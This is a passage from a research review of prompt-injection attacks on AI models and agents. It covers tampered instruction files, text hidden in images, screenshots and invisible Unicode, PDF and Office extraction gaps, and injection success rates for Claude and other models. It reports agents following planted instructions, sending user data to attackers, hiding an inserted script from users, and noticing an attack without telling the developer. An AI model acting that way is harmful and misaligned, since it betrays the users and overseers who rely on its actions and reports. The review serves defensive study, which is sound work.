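Tests in early 2025 had already shown that models often failed to follow the system message when it conflicted with the user's. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairs of incompatible formatting requirements, one in the system message and the other in the user's. The models followed a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the one in the system message in only 10% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. These shares count replies that satisfied neither requirement as failures, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of decided replies in WhoWins.

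One of the pairs combined a requirement for all capitals with one for all lowercase. When neither had priority, all six models leaned towards lowercase, so the supplier's line may also have to overcome this preference for lowercase.

Plain statements about priority had a large effect on these models. When Geng and colleagues labelled the two requirements and added a sentence saying which came first, Llama-3.1-70B followed the preferred one 76% of the time, up from 14%. The rate was 80% when the sentence was in the user message instead of the system message, so the statement worked without the system role. Laddha and colleagues report that in the version of the study published in 2026, a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user message also influenced models more than the system role did. An attacker could type such a phrase too, though these experiments tested ordinary requirements and not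 attacks.

Claims of authority can also change a model's answers to factual questions. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The claimed authority seems to account for most of the effect. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most, while a control note in a matching format changed at most 2.9%.

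In most of the models, the verified source was also more persuasive than a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra then looked for directions in the models' hidden states that corresponded to each kind of endorsement. In three open models, removing the direction for sources reduced agreement with a wrong source by 65 to 80 points, much more than removing the direction for users did. Training a model not to give in to its users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept claims in a document marked as verified.

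Believing a claim is different from obeying a command. Some deference to sources is appropriate, because a person who asks a question usually wants the model to use good ones. The experiment did not test whether a "verified" label makes a planted instruction more effective. Ye and colleagues provide closer evidence, having found that commands attributed to the user succeeded most often.

Formatting can also affect refusals. In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer reported that requests laid out like a policy file could weaken the effect of models' safety training.

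### Instruction files for coding agents

A real instruction file doesn't need to claim authority, because the agent's software already presents it to the model as guidance for the project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites Galster and colleagues, who found such files in 90.6% of repositories that developers had configured for coding agents. The 480 files collected for *Beyond the Payload* (2026) included 234 named AGENTS.md, a format that several agents share, and 110 named CLAUDE.md, the format of Anthropic's Claude Code. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's German news report *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). An edited AGENTS.md can therefore now reach more agents.

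Agents often follow these files, but not reliably. In research summarised in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices unless the team added a one-sentence fix. In another project, agents complied with 67% of rules given only in the prompt, and with 88% when software outside the model also checked them. Anthropic describes the file as context, not enforced configuration, so developers can't count on agents to follow a safety rule in it.

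McMillan, cited in the same summary, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found no detectable effect of a file's structure on compliance. Layout makes the invoice line look authoritative, but it seems to matter little once the agent's software has loaded a file as instructions. An outsider then only needs to get text into the file, without imitating an authoritative format.

Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* criticises the AGENTS.md specification for having no security model and no guidance for software that loads files from untrusted sources. The company demonstrated the problem in VS Code Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's code editor, with a file that made the agent email internal data. The company argues that a developer would take the file for documentation, while the agent treats it as policy.

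### Tampered files and the makers' responses

In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security published an attack on rules files, which the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot use as equivalents of AGENTS.md. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rules file that looked harmless to a reviewer but contained instructions in invisible characters. When the researchers asked for a simple web page, both tools added a script from an outside address. The hidden instructions prohibited mentioning the script, and neither tool mentioned it in its reply, SC Media reported.

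Cursor said the risk was the users' responsibility and kept that position after Pillar sent more details. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May 2025, however, GitHub (2025) introduced a warning for files on its website that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning covers the part of the attack that human reviewers could not have caught, but not harmful instructions written in visible text.

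Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports a case from October 2026 in which an AGENTS.md file disguised as ordinary engineering notes was in a customer's Downloads folder rather than a shared repository. A coding agent working in that folder followed the file and tried to install a known malicious package, which Forever's software blocked. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, as Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

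In Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the package, Codex carried out the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but it complied about half the time with a different file that asked for a settings change that would expose the user's login token. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the files asked for different things. Forever produced the figures itself and, as KIberblick points out, sells monitoring for such agents.

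Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. This slightly overstates the case, because a maker could, for example, refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder, or ask the user to approve any instruction file that has appeared since the last session. Both measures would make the agent somewhat less convenient to use, and the second would depend on users reading the file.

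Makers have a clearer task when ordinary software acts on a settings file without involving the model. On 1 September 2026, the company Manifold Security disclosed flaws of this kind in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026), a repository's settings for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, could make an agent's start-up routine run another program. This happened before the model had processed anything and before any request for approval, so the model could not have prevented it. The Korean news article *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행* (송, 2026) reported that four of the eight flaws were still unresolved in early September. OpenAI had separately published three Codex vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue.

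Demonstrations like Pillar's and Forever's show that a tampered instruction file can mislead an agent, but attackers or researchers had refined those files for a particular action. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) found much less effect in a more systematic test, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*. They planted files that presented the removal of defensive checks as good engineering practice, then gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code and to another agent, OpenCode, which they ran with two different models. Compared with runs without a file, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. In 30 of 204 comparisons of the same task with and without a file, exactly one of the two results was secure. The secure result came from the run with the file in 15 of those 30 cases, as one would expect from chance.

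The agents may have given little weight to general advice that conflicted with good practice, whereas Forever's file contained an instruction to take a specific action. But Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each task only once per condition and could not have distinguished a change of fewer than six tasks from chance, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

They also checked what the agents told the developer, which matters if makers leave the reviewing to users. Claude Code named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. It called the file an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions, but named the file in only four of those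 sessions' final messages. Noticing the attack did not reliably protect the code either. Compared with the run without a file, the code was less secure in three of those 18 sessions and more secure in two.

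## What happens when the instruction is in an image or screenshot?

A tampered instruction file reaches a coding agent as text, which a reviewer can open and a filter can search. If the supplier instead sends a photograph of the invoice, the line about capital letters arrives as pixels. A vision-language model can still read the line and may follow it.

### How a model reads words in a picture

The software stores each dot, or pixel, as a few numbers for its colour. Typically, a neural network called a vision encoder divides the photograph into small patches and computes a list of numbers describing each one. Another component converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the model processes them in one sequence with the employee's typed question. If the encoder captures the letters' shapes well enough, the model can quote the words or act on them, even though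 no part of the software has converted them to text.

The contents of a picture can affect a language model's internal activity even if the model was trained only on text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that individual neurons inside such a model became active in response to particular things in an image. Changing the activity of these neurons could remove the corresponding concept from the model's caption, so they helped produce the caption.

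Unless the application transcribes the image first, a text filter checks only the employee's harmless question, and escaping can't alter the instruction because it is stored as pixels rather than characters.

An attacker who puts the instruction in an image can't use it to insert a real special token. In some set-ups, the text tokenizer mistakenly converts a typed copy of a special token into the real one, but images don't pass through that tokenizer. A picture of the token could still mislead the model by its appearance.

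### Early attacks with misleading labels

Researchers knew that written words could mislead image models before those models could follow instructions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to writing about it. One unit responded to piggy banks and also to a row of dollar signs. By triggering that unit, OpenAI could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these tricks typographic attacks and found that photographed handwriting was enough to carry them out. In the best-known example, described by the technology news site The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because a handwritten note labelled it as one.

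CLIP could only choose between labels, so the worst a misleading note could cause was a wrong label. Later studies found that misleading text also made GPT-4V and other chat models worse at recognising images. The weakness was therefore broader than OpenAI had thought. According to The Decoder, OpenAI regarded it as a peculiarity of CLIP that came from training on images and text together. Chat models can also take text in an image as an instruction, as Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023.

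### Typed and pictured requests compared

Instructions may work better in an image than as typed text, because developers have done most of their safety training on text and a model might not apply that training to words in an image. Some early tests on open models fit this idea. In one of them, FigStep, harmful requests put into images succeeded 82.5% of the time.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that models were no more likely to comply with harmful requests in images than with the same requests typed as text. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection, each both as typed text and as plain black text in an image. The images came in twelve text sizes, with a typed note asking the model to follow the instructions in the picture. The team also tilted, blurred or recoloured some images, or added noise. GPT-4o judged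 whether each model had complied.

| Model | Typed | Image, most effective text size | Image, smallest text size | Image, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% | 25.2% |

Typed requests succeeded about five times as often as requests shown as images on GPT-4o, and about twice as often on Claude. The difference was modest on Mistral and negligible on Qwen. The comparison slightly favours the images, because the table gives their best result out of twelve sizes.

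One type of request accounts for part of the gap on GPT-4o. In 23% of the requests, a program had added a string of characters optimised to make models comply. On GPT-4o, these requests succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed but only 4.9% of the time in an image, perhaps because their effect depends on exact tokens that an image doesn't reproduce. Excluding them narrows the gap from fivefold to threefold, with success rates of roughly 23% for typed requests and 8% for those in images, based on the study's breakdown by type. The gap on Claude stays at about twofold.

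The result also doesn't show that images are a poor choice for attacking a real product. Balakrishnan and colleagues had turned off the provider's filters for the three commercial models, so typed requests reached those models unchecked. A product's text filter would have blocked some of the typed requests but might have let the pictured ones through. An attacker might therefore accept a lower success rate with the model to get past the filter.

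The study calls these attacks prompt injection, but it mostly measures something closer to jailbreaking. The typed note asked the model to follow the image, so the model had no reason to treat the instructions as coming from someone other than the user. A model that refuses a harmful request in a picture might still follow the line about capital letters.

### Does distance predict success?

Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected that an attack works when the model represents the picture much as it would represent the same words typed. They could not look inside the commercial models, so they used two separate embedding models, which turn both images and text into lists of numbers that one can compare. They then calculated the distance

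*d* = ‖ *v*/‖*v*‖ − *t*/‖*t*‖ ‖

where *v* is the list for the image and *t* the list for the typed text. Dividing each list by its own length leaves only its direction. The distance is 0 when the two directions are identical and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

Across the twelve text sizes, success was higher where the distance was smaller. The correlation ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with one embedding model, depending on the target, and from −0.81 to −0.93 with the other. (A correlation of −1 would mean the points lie on a falling straight line.) The relationship also held for the blurred, tilted and recoloured images.

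These correlations may reflect little more than the fact that a model has to be able to read a request before it can comply. Each is based on only twelve averages. On all four models, success rose steeply as the text became legible and then changed little, while the distance mostly kept falling. Some of the study's other results don't fit the idea that distance determines success. Slightly tilted and moderately blurred images were almost equally far from the typed text, at 1.15 and 1.16, but Mistral complied with 38% of the tilted requests and 74% of the blurred ones. One group of automatically generated prompts had the smallest average distance of all but never succeeded as images on GPT-4o.

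Tilting halved the success rate on Mistral but left the rate on GPT-4o unchanged. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as less affected than Mistral, but Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, which is proportionally a slightly larger drop. A developer who tests one model with damaged or distorted images therefore can't assume that another would react the same way.

### When a person and a model read different words

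In these experiments, a person looking at a clear version of the picture would have read the same words as the model, but people and models can also read different words in the same image. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested models on images in which two phrases of equal length lie on top of each other. One phrase is drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Their collection of 300 such images is called DecoyBench.

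Ten people read both the outlined phrase and the shaded phrase correctly in 96% of the images. Six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined phrase in 80% to nearly 100% of images, but none read the shaded phrase in more than 1%. A prompt that explained the two layers and how to look for the shading hardly helped. It made several models report a second phrase more often, but that phrase was usually unrelated to the shaded one.

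When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to an eighth of their width, neither people nor models could read the outlines any more. The models now read the shaded phrase in 94% to 100% of images, about as well as the human participants. The sharp outlines had evidently kept them from recognising the shaded letters. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models may prioritise fine detail over shading when an image contains both.

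The models only had to transcribe the text, so the study doesn't show whether they would obey a phrase they read this way. It also used only one style of lettering, English text and a small group of readers. Within those limits, it clearly shows that a person and a model can read different words in the same file. Because the words read can change with the image's size, software that checks the image at one size can read a different phrase from a model that receives it at another.

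### When the application changes the picture

With images at full size, people in DecoyBench saw everything the model read and more. An attacker wants the model to read something people don't see, and applications can make this possible by resizing images. Many shrink a large picture before passing it to the model, often without telling the user.

Shrinking a picture discards information. The software calculates each pixel of the small picture from several pixels of the large one, so many different large pictures can produce the same small one. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares this to sampling a moving patterned ribbon at regular intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the samples are taken, the ribbon reconstructed from them can have a completely different pattern. An attacker can therefore make a picture that looks harmless at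 full size but shows readable text once the application has shrunk it. Researchers had used similar tricks against older image-recognition systems, which accepted images of only one size.

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack in August 2025 on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. Two other weaknesses made this possible. The program did not preview the image, and its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action by default without asking the user.

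The company also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the uploaded picture at its original size, so a user who checked it there would have seen a different image from the one the model received. Trail of Bits gave no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the mismatch existed in several products but not how reliably an attacker could use it.

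Trail of Bits would prefer that applications limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. The application would then reject the photograph of the invoice if it was too large, and whoever made a smaller copy could look at the result. If an application must change an image, Trail of Bits says it should show the user the version the model will process, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. It advises against just choosing a shrinking method that seems harder to exploit, because the problem isn't confined to the methods it tested.

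A preview only helps if somebody looks at it. An employee who uploads one invoice may check it, but nobody is there to do so when a company processes thousands overnight. Trail of Bits therefore most emphasizes requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, a measure that doesn't depend on detecting the text.

### Agents that act on what they see

A computer-use agent operates software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It receives everything on the screen as an image, including advertisements, chat messages and email subject lines. An attacker therefore doesn't need anyone to upload a file, and the instruction can be visible because the person who set the task may not be watching.

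*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 306 cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case the user asks for something ordinary, such as a cheap pair of glasses or a summary of the news, and the agent comes across a visible instruction to do something else. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in a message on the other two. It might tell the agent to delete a file, pass on private information, or both. Three language models read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their votes matched human judgements 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completion.

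Cao and colleagues tested computer-use agents, which could work with files and programs on the machine as well as the web, and browser agents, which could only use web pages. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
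| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

The study's headline figures, up to 51% for computer-use agents and up to 100% for browser agents, are the highest values in the full version of this table. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the 51% result but completed none of the attacker's tasks on the BBC site, so an agent's behaviour on one kind of site evidently did not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

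The 100% result also doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the planted instructions were both visible on the screen and present in the page's code, which browser agents can read as text. Anthropic's computer-use agents worked from screenshots, so their lower rates are better evidence about images.

Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' greater resistance to Anthropic's protections, which included training against injected instructions and an extra layer of defence in the agent software. The browser agents had no such layer. The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of agent also faced different cases, since many of the computer-use tasks involved local files. On Messenger, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse as a computer-use agent than as a browser agent. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the protections.

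Adding a warning about injected instructions to the system prompt made attacks succeed less often for some combinations of model and site and more often for others. The effect of timing also varied by model. Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable when the instruction was on the first screen it saw, and Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable when the instruction came later.

The user's task made a much larger difference in one comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in only 17% when it just had to summarise them. Sending information to somebody fits into a job that already involves writing messages. If the same holds for invoices, an assistant that only summarises them is at less risk from a planted payment request than one that also pays them. A mismatch between the instruction and the task would also help to explain the low rates on the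 BBC site, where the computer-use agents only had to summarise the news and a pop-up asked for something else. Sonnet 3.5 identified the instruction as an attack in about two thirds of cases there, whereas the two Claude models did so in fewer than 16% of cases on email.

### What developers report about newer models

The models in VPI-Bench date from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic has since reported large improvements. To interpret its figures, readers need to know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the model worked alone or with the additional safeguards of a finished product. VentureBeat singled out the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because it breaks down attack success rates this way. The table combines those figures with some of the results for the later Claude Mythos Preview in *Prompt Injection Robustness* and with The Decoder's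 report on Claude Opus 5.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | No | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | No | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Yes | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, browser | Not given | No | 80.4% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Opus 4.6, browser | Not given | Yes | 7.4% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
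| Mythos Preview, computer use | 1 | Not given | 0.4% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Mythos Preview, browser | Not given | No | 0.7% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Mythos Preview, browser | Not given | Yes | 0% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Opus 5, browser | Not given | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |

The first two rows describe the same model without safeguards, yet anyone who saw only one of them would form a very different opinion of it. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works would be

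1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 17.8%, eight independent attempts would reach 79%. Opus 4.6 took 200 to reach that rate, so the attempts can't have been independent. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some test scenarios and nearly always failed in others. Which row matters more to a company using such an agent depends on the attacker. Someone who can send only one email succeeds at roughly the single-attempt rate, while someone who can keep changing a web page and trying again gets closer to the rate after 200 attempts.

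Safeguards also helped much more in the browser, where they cut attack success against Opus 4.6 from 80.4% to 7.4%, than in computer use, where they cut it from 78.6% to 57.1%. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment without any safeguards, so its safety when editing code did not indicate that it would be safe when operating a screen.

Attack success percentages can measure different things in different publications. The browser figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview match whole numbers out of 148 test scenarios, so 80.4% means that the attacker succeeded in 119 of them. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the share of individual attempts that worked. An attacker who succeeds once in every environment would score 100% by the first measure and 1% by the second. The post's chart shows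 separate results for the model alone, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones, so at least those three conditions can be compared with one another.

Such differences are too small to explain the progress between models. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that, on the same computer-use measure, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.4% against Mythos Preview. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports that the model's biggest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection when coding, using a computer and browsing. The Decoder reports that in a general injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security firm, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

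Opus 5's 0% attack success rate in the browser comes from 129 test scenarios. If these were a random sample of the attacks the model will meet, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample, and attackers will look for methods the tests left out. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

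The role spoofing that worked on Opus 5 in Edelman and colleagues' experiments is one such method. Those attacks put typed imitations of message boundaries in tool results, whereas Anthropic's result concerns web pages, so both findings can be correct. Nobody seems to have tested whether a picture of a message boundary would work as well as a typed one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test included, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some cases. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the safeguards of its finished products, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model that refuses fewer malicious requests is more likely to carry out a disguised instruction if it mistakes it for the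 user's.

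## How can a document show a person one thing and a model another?

When the supplier sends a photograph of the invoice, the employee and the model start from the same picture. With a PDF, the employee sees the drawn page, while the model often works from text that software extracts from the file, and the format doesn't require the two to match. The supplier could make the line about capital letters appear in the extracted text but not on the page. The supplier could also show the employee one price and give the model another, without including any instruction.

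### Two paths through a PDF

A PDF is mostly a list of commands for painting pages. To put the word "total" on an invoice, the file gives a font, a position and a code for each letter. The PDF viewer looks up each code in the font and paints the matching shape. It doesn't need to identify the first shape as a "t" to paint it.

To search a PDF for "total", software has to turn the codes in the file back into characters and put them in a sensible order. Copying a passage requires the same step, and so does a screen reader, which speaks the text aloud for people who cannot see the page. PDFs can therefore contain a second set of information, including a table that links codes to characters and labels that mark headings and paragraphs. *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, guidance from the web standards organisation W3C, lists searching, indexing, file conversion and assistive technology among the uses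 of such labels. An author can also attach replacement text to part of a page, for instance where an ornamental drawing stands for the first letter of a chapter.

Text extraction for language models usually follows this second path. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that PDF is older than language models and that its standard has never required the text extracted from a page to match what the page displays.

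The page a person sees and the text a model receives can differ even when nobody intends it. *Why PDF/A's conformance level "b" fails machine reading* (Hendall, 2026) describes archive files that meet the basic level of a preservation standard but lack the table of characters, because that level guarantees only how a page looks. Extraction software then has to guess the text. It may return nothing or nonsense, but Hendall considers plausible text with a few wrong characters more dangerous, because no error message appears.

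A PDF can also store its text in a different order from the one a person would read. *What you may be missing when you search PDF documents* (Johnson, 2016) shows two pages that look identical, but most search tools of the time could find the phrase "final check" on only one of them because the other file stored its words out of order.

### Web pages and Office files

A web page keeps its text separate from the styling rules that control how it looks. Those rules can hide text for good reasons, such as keeping a menu closed until somebody clicks it. A browser applies the rules before showing the page to a person, but a program that only extracts the text can skip that step.

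MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, describes two ways to read the text in part of a web page. One returns everything, including text that the styling hides. The other leaves out hidden text, but the browser has to work out the page's layout first. Many text extractors work like the first, which is simpler and needs no browser.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, one in a visible note and five hidden from visitors. The visible note and three of the hidden instructions reached the model as ordinary page text. The extractor dropped the other two because they were in parts of the page's code that it did not treat as text, not because visitors couldn't see them.

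Office files can also show a person and a model different text. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) ran ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 31 places where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, an extractor returned text that the normal view hides, and in the other 12 it dropped text that the view shows, such as a footer.

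Spreadsheets store a value separately from the way they display it. In Li's example, a budget total appears as $1,000 although the cell contains 1,000,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. Accountants often display figures this way on purpose, with a heading indicating that they are in thousands. A person then correctly reads the total as $1 million, but a model given the heading and the stored number could read it as $1 billion.

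Legitimate files often contain content that a reader doesn't see. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, Li found hidden text in 7% of Word files, speaker notes in 71% of presentations, and a displayed value that differed materially from the stored one in 7% of spreadsheets. Unseen content alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### Characters with no visible form

Even plain text can contain more than a person sees. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. Some join neighbouring letters in Indian scripts or combine several emoji into one, and others control the direction of the text. The tokenizer still converts these characters into tokens, so the model receives them along with the visible words.

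Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), a study of hidden marks in training data, describes in its appendix a check of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. It reports that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, but warns that some may show up in other browsers or editors.

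An attacker can spell out a message in such characters, but a model has to decode the message before following it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models do this by adding an invisible instruction to each trivia question, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. The five models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and three Claude models, the newest of which was Haiku 4.5.

| What the model had | Share of replies that followed the invisible instruction |
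|---|---|
| No hint and no tools | At most 1.1% |
| No hint, but able to run code | 0% to 11% |
| An explanation of the encoding, and able to run code | Up to 98–100% for the most susceptible models |

The last row measures whether a model can decode the message when told how. An outsider who controls only a document usually can't add that explanation to the developer's prompt, so the first two rows are closer to an ordinary attack. They may still understate the risk today, because the models are old and newer ones may need less help. Graves's low rates also don't hold for every application. In a 2025 demonstration by Pillar Security, two coding tools followed instructions written in invisible characters in tampered rules files.

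### When the two views agree

Extracted text never matches a page exactly, but a lost column or colour usually doesn't matter. Liu and Ming compare claims instead of characters so that their definition of a mismatch excludes such losses but includes a changed price.

Suppose the small company's manager reads a new contract with the supplier and approves it. On the page, payment is due 60 days after each invoice, and the company gets a 2% discount if it pays within ten days. The assistant then reads the same file to fill in the payment calendar, but in the extracted text payment is due after 14 days. Let V be the set of claims a person can see and X the set of claims in the extracted text:

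V = {due after 60 days, 2% discount}

X = {due after 14 days, 2% discount}

Liu and Ming set two conditions, which apply only to material claims, meaning those that would change the result of the task. The first, soundness, is that the extracted text adds nothing material:

X ⊆ V

The second, completeness, is that it omits nothing material:

V ⊆ X

The contract fails both conditions because the 14-day term is only in X and the 60-day term is only in V. Other changes would break only one condition, as the table shows.

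| Payment terms in the extracted text | Adds nothing | Omits nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days, 2% discount | Yes | Yes |
| 60 days, 2% discount, 5% late fee | No | Yes |
| 60 days | Yes | No |
| 14 days, 2% discount | No | No |

The conditions depend on the task, so the same file can pass for one question and fail for another. If the manager asks only for the supplier's address, all four versions are equally good. A company that stores contracts for later questions doesn't know which claims will matter, so it would have to treat almost any changed term as a failure.

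The definition also applies to the model's answer. If the assistant notices both dates and reports the conflict, the manager can still find out what the page shows. A model can also misread a contract that was extracted without errors, so that its answer breaks the conditions even though the extracted text met them.

If a dishonest supplier printed the 14-day term on the page, the manager could refuse it. Hiding the difference helps the supplier only if somebody relies on the visible page, and Li considers the risk greatest when the person who inspects a file is not the one who acts on the model's output. That was the case here, because the manager approved the contract and the payment date came from the assistant's calendar.

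The hidden line about capital letters fits this definition less well because it is an instruction, not a claim about the contract or the invoice. It would still reach the model through the same gap between what a person sees and what the model reads.

### Twenty-five gaps in PDFs

Liu and Ming identified 25 ways in which a PDF's extracted text can differ from its page, and sorted them into four families.

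| Family | Gaps | How the two views come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The page shows one wording, and the file supplies another as the text of the same passage |
| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | The file contains text that a reader cannot see on the page |
| Reading-order split | 3 | All the words are visible, but the extractor returns them in a different order |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | Information for turning shapes into characters is missing or misleading, and some extractors recover the wrong ones |

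Only the second family hides text, so a filter that removed everything invisible would leave the other 14 gaps open.

Reordering text can reverse an obligation. Li built a slide on which a person reads that the contractor indemnifies the client, meaning it covers the client's losses. Some extractors return the same three words in the opposite order, so the client covers the contractor's losses. A check that compared only which words appeared on the slide and in the extracted text would find no difference.

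Liu and Ming first tested the gaps on 16 PDF processing stacks, the programs that read a PDF and produce its text. Ten could also draw pages, so Liu and Ming could compare the text each program produced with the page it drew. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, with nine, and Pdfium, an open-source engine, had the most, with 22. Acrobat's count is low partly because it failed to export any text from some test files, and Liu and Ming did not count those failures as gaps.

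They report that every gap worked on at least one stack. This was almost certain from the start, since they had kept only candidates that produced a stable difference between page and text, and had found them using several of the same programs. Their finding that no program was free of gaps is more informative. Even software that both draws a page and extracts its text does not reliably keep the two consistent.

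The second test asked whether the wrong text would reach users of commercial AI services. Liu and Ming wrote realistic one-page documents, each with a claim or a short answer that appeared only in the extracted text. They sent these to seven services with an ordinary request to summarise the document or answer a question about it. They also examined each document by hand in ten PDF programs to find out what a person would see.

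When Liu and Ming took their measurements in March 2026, the number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 on Gemini 3 to 21 on GPT-5.4. They counted a gap as exposed if the planted content came through in at least one of ten attempts. This low threshold made little difference, because 161 of the 169 combinations of service, gap and request type that worked at all did so in at least eight attempts out of ten. Liu and Ming also removed the gaps from the documents and repeated the requests 1,260 times. The planted content never appeared, so the models had not been inventing it.

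The figures are counts from a catalogue and do not measure how many PDFs in circulation have altered text. A service with 12 gaps is not necessarily safer than one with 21, because an attacker needs only one gap that works.

### How much depends on the software

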